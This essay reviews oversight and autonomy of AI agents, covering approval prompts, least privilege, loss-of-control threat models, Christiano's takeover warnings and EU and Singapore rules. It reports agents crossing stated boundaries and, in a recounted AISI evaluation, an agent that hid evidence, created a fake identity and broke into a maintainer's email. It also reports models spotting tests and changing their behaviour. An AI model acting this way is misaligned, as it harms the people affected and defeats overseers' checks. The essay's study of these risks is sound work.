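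Their case is strongest on security. On the first four steps of their scale, developers control the code an agent can use, so they can, for example, block it from contacting third parties. An agent that writes its own code could create a vulnerability that no developer foresaw. Actions that are harmless on their own can also cause harm in combination. Evaluators can't list every combination beforehand, so more testing would reduce this worry but not remove it.

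They also warn that people are more likely to wrongly trust a system that is right most of the time. In the earlier example, if a better model cut the error rate from 0.5% to 0.2%, and reviewers trusted it enough to stop checking, 18% of tasks would contain an uncaught error, the same share as before.

Mitchell and colleagues cite a false alarm in 1980, when computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and discovered the mistake. This is a good argument for keeping people involved, but those people had independent evidence to consult, and someone asked for approval after seeing only the faulty report would have been much less useful.

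According to Mitchell and colleagues, supporters of full autonomy hope it could compensate for human error or help scientists understand human intelligence. Some also expect artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most kinds of work, to be fully autonomous, and believe it could help with problems such as climate change and hunger. Mitchell and colleagues argue that people should keep some control even then.

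The paper's conclusion is also narrower than its title. An unattended coding job in a locked sandbox can be L5 and still remain within predefined constraints. The paper's objection to full autonomy applies much more clearly to an agent that can rewrite its own instructions and run any command on its owner's computer. The objection is therefore mainly to removing limits, and a company could respect it while letting agents work alone for hours.

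### Approving and intervening

Anthropic agrees that people should be able to stop an agent but opposes requiring them to approve every action, which it expects would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. It argues that effective oversight means "being in a position to intervene when it matters", and thinks it is too early for regulators to mandate particular forms of human involvement.

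The best evidence for this view is how badly people perform when they are prompted constantly. In Anthropic's August study, professional testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. A reviewer who caught errors at that rate would leave an uncaught error in 35% of the invented tasks, barely better than the 39% with no review. *Approval is not oversight*, an opinion piece by the software vendor Unless, describes a permission prompt as a queue that people learn to clear.

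People can also be careless when reviewing AI output outside permission prompts. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled material with AI assistance. Participants were less likely to correct the AI's mistakes when a correction took extra effort or when they thought well of AI. Reviewers may also lose the skill they need. In a clinical study that Bengio and colleagues cite, doctors' ability to detect tumours without AI was about 6% lower after several months of AI-assisted diagnosis.

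Asking less often helps only if the software asks about the right actions. Suppose it shows the reviewer ten of the 100 actions, and the reviewer, who now has time to think, catches 90% of the errors among them. If those ten include 80% of the serious errors, the reviewer catches 72% overall, and an uncaught error remains in 13% of tasks, compared with 18% when every action prompts a review. If they include only half of the serious errors, the figure rises to 24%. The break-even point is two thirds, because 90% of two thirds is 60%, the share caught with a prompt for every action. A customer can't know whether a product is above that point unless someone has tested how it selects actions.

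Anthropic's standard, that a person be in a position to intervene, is also harder to meet than it sounds, because that person has to see what the agent is doing, understand it and have time to act. Anthropic acknowledges that software is unusually easy to supervise because developers can test and compare the results before release. In law, medicine or finance, checking an answer may take as much expertise as producing it.

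Anthropic wants models to recognise their own uncertainty and raise it with the user. Its *Trustworthy agents* gives the example of an agent submitting receipts from a business trip. The expense system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly limit, and the agent, which doesn't have the limit, asks whether to look up the expense policy before trying again. The user can answer quickly, but gets the chance only if the agent recognises that it lacks information. A developer could measure how often an agent does so.

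Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, also argue that agents need more than a human in the loop. They use scientific work to examine auditing an agent afterwards, monitoring it as it runs and steering it. In the invoice example, an audit would find the 96 bad invoices, which is enough if nobody has sent them yet. Monitoring might reveal the wrong tax rate after the first few invoices, and steering would let the user correct it without starting again.

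Anthropic sells agents and would lose from a rule that slowed them down, but readers don't have to trust the company to accept its argument. In Yan's experiment, which was unrelated to Claude Code, people who had to approve every action also let much of the overreach through. Both results weaken the case for requiring approval of every action, but not for requiring it for a few consequential ones.

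### Control as ordinary engineering

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compare AI to electricity or the internet in *AI as Normal Technology*. They accept that it could transform society, but reject treating it as a separate species or a potentially superintelligent entity. According to a critical response, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, they expect people and organisations to keep control of AI and controlling it to become a growing part of people's jobs.

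In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor list methods of control that go well beyond approval, including auditing, monitoring and fail-safes. They also list circuit breakers, which halt a system when it crosses a limit, such as 20 emails to one address in a day; least privilege, which gives a program only the access it needs; and formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to establish that software obeys a rule. They see only a small role for having a person review every decision, because the reviewer would tend to approve decisions without scrutiny or the product would lose to a less safe competitor.

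Least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its task requires, can reduce uncaught errors more than better reviewing can. If these limits made 80% of the agent's serious errors impossible, the error rate in the example would fall from 0.5% to 0.1%. With the same reviewer, uncaught errors would remain in 4% of tasks instead of 18%. Without the limits, the reviewer would have to catch 92% of the errors to get the same result.

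This approach fits most of the known incidents, in which agents had more access than their tasks required or no limit on how often they could act. But it doesn't justify skipping evaluation. Engineers test ordinary products before sale, and a company can't choose a sensible limit for a circuit breaker without knowing how the agent normally behaves.

Its weak point is the assumption that an agent won't work against its controls. An electrician can rely on a fuse partly because electricity doesn't look for a way around it. The agents in ScopeBench often crossed stated boundaries to reach their goal, though a technical block might have stopped them. If future agents become good at getting around technical blocks too, testing each control by itself will be less reassuring.

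### From unsupervised agents to catastrophic risk

Some researchers fear that AI systems could escape human control. Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. For this to happen, they write, the systems must be able to undermine control and tend to use that ability harmfully, and people must deploy them where they have the opportunity.

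The autonomy customers give agents mostly affects the third condition. Bengio and colleagues divide this condition into the importance of the systems an agent works with, its access to resources, and its permissions, such as whether it may run code, make payments or open accounts. They add that competition can push companies to cut back on safeguards. In February 2026 they judged that AI systems showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, but not at a level that would enable loss of control, partly because agents failed at long tasks. Agents have improved much since then, so that judgement may no longer hold.

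Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI on people's ratings of its answers, now thinks an AI takeover could come soon. He heads the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) says he had long expected AI to develop fairly gradually and safely. In a lecture in Toronto in November, he defined a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursuing their own goals "call the shots" and no ordinary person or president could stop them. According to Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, he put the chance of a takeover within three years at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

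An OpenAI board member told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he puts the risk of an AI takeover in the next year closer to 10% than to 1%. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that he was speaking as a private citizen and admitted that his call for a pause is not widely shared. Constantin also reports that the board member changed his mind partly because of hundreds of mathematical results that systems from OpenAI and Anthropic produced in about a month.

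Christiano argues that developers reward a model for scoring well rather than for doing what people want, so the model may learn to get the score by other means. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) recounts Christiano's main example, from a UK AI Security Institute evaluation of Claude earlier this year. An agent posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, to complete a challenge. When a human maintainer stood in the way, the agent hid evidence, created a second identity to argue that its request was reasonable and broke into the maintainer's email. Christiano fears that a much more capable system with the same habits could do this to a company or a government.

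He also doubts that tests would give enough warning. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that he said in another of the lectures that systems can recognise when someone is testing them and adjust their behaviour. To use the rates in the earlier table, a test might suggest an error rate of 0.05% when the rate in real use is 0.5%. A user who relied on the test and skipped review would expect serious errors in 5% of tasks and get them in 39%. If Christiano is right, evaluation cannot replace oversight, and developers also need to monitor agents after release.

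The research on these dangers is less conclusive than his forecasts. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, such as deception and self-preservation. They call the overall case "weakly plausible", which rates the strength of the evidence, not the probability of losing control. No study scored highly on whether its findings apply outside the laboratory. They also point out that responsible researchers may never be able to test the most dangerous abilities realistically, so the evidence is weak partly because researchers are cautious.

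Uuk and colleagues and Bengio and colleagues disagree about whether models can tell when they are being tested. Uuk and colleagues rate situational awareness, a system's ability to use information about itself and its circumstances, "weakly implausible", mainly because the most rigorous study found against it. Bengio and colleagues say that models now regularly identify tests as tests. The two differ partly because Uuk and colleagues covered systems only up to mid-2025. Uuk and colleagues also worry that a model may only be repeating memorised facts about itself. But a model that behaves differently in a test makes the result unreliable whether or not it has real self-knowledge, so developers have good reason to plan for the problem.

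*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that current evidence concerns particular capabilities and doesn't show that today's systems could cause a full loss of control. It adds that people could also cause loss of control deliberately by releasing highly agentic systems.

Evidence from commercial products gives some support to the third of Bengio and colleagues' conditions, because people do give agents broad access, approve dangerous commands without much thought and sometimes cannot reach the off-switch. It provides much less support for the idea that agents have harmful aims. Coding agents that exceeded their authority in Yang and colleagues' tests were mostly guessing at rules nobody had told them. A deleted inbox is a reliability failure, which Bengio and colleagues treat separately from loss of control.

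Safer products would also not address much of Christiano's concern. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he argues that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could become too capable for people to control. He therefore mainly proposes that AI companies stop improving their training methods until they can protect those methods from theft, and that they stop training larger models for now. People can want better tests of shopping agents even if they think his forecast of a takeover is far too high, but those who share it would not expect the tests to prevent one.

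### What the rules demand

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard its output and stop it, and the design must help them stay aware that they may rely on it too much. The oversight measures must be in proportion to the system's risks, context and level of autonomy, but Article 14 doesn't define those levels or set a test for each. Other articles require testing of high-risk systems whatever their autonomy. "High-risk" covers uses such as hiring and credit scoring, so an agent that only books holidays would normally fall outside these duties.

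The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most of these duties. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. Uuk and colleagues note that the EU's separate Code of Practice for general-purpose AI lists loss of control as a risk that developers must assess. However, the Code applies to model developers, not to every company that builds an agent on a model.

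Singapore's voluntary Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published in January 2026, covers more of these products than Article 14 does. It advises organisations to limit an agent's tools and autonomy beforehand, decide which steps need a person's approval, test the agent before deployment and monitor it afterwards. It treats autonomy as one factor in an agent's risk but doesn't set a minimum test result for each level of autonomy.

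Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, from September 2026, tells the company's own models to put human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026). A model must accept shutdown, and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and plans for a revised version to guide development from 2027. The draft describes the behaviour that a test should look for, but it doesn't require a model to pass a particular test before it gets more autonomy.

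None of the three therefore ties a required test to an autonomy level. ExxonMobil's internal procedure comes closer, because it lowers a system's permitted autonomy when the risk is too high. If the risk is unacceptable even at A1, the lowest level, Zheng and colleagues require developers to redesign the system. The two highest levels need much stronger justification and safeguards, but reviewers judge these with the company's general risk questionnaire rather than a fixed test. The autonomy certificates that Feng and colleagues proposed would require tests for a stated level.

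A rule of this kind would have to require more evidence for longer unattended runs. To show with 95% confidence that an agent makes a serious error in no more than 5% of its 100-action tasks, a developer would need about 6,000 actions without a serious error. For 1,000-action tasks, the developer would need about 60,000.
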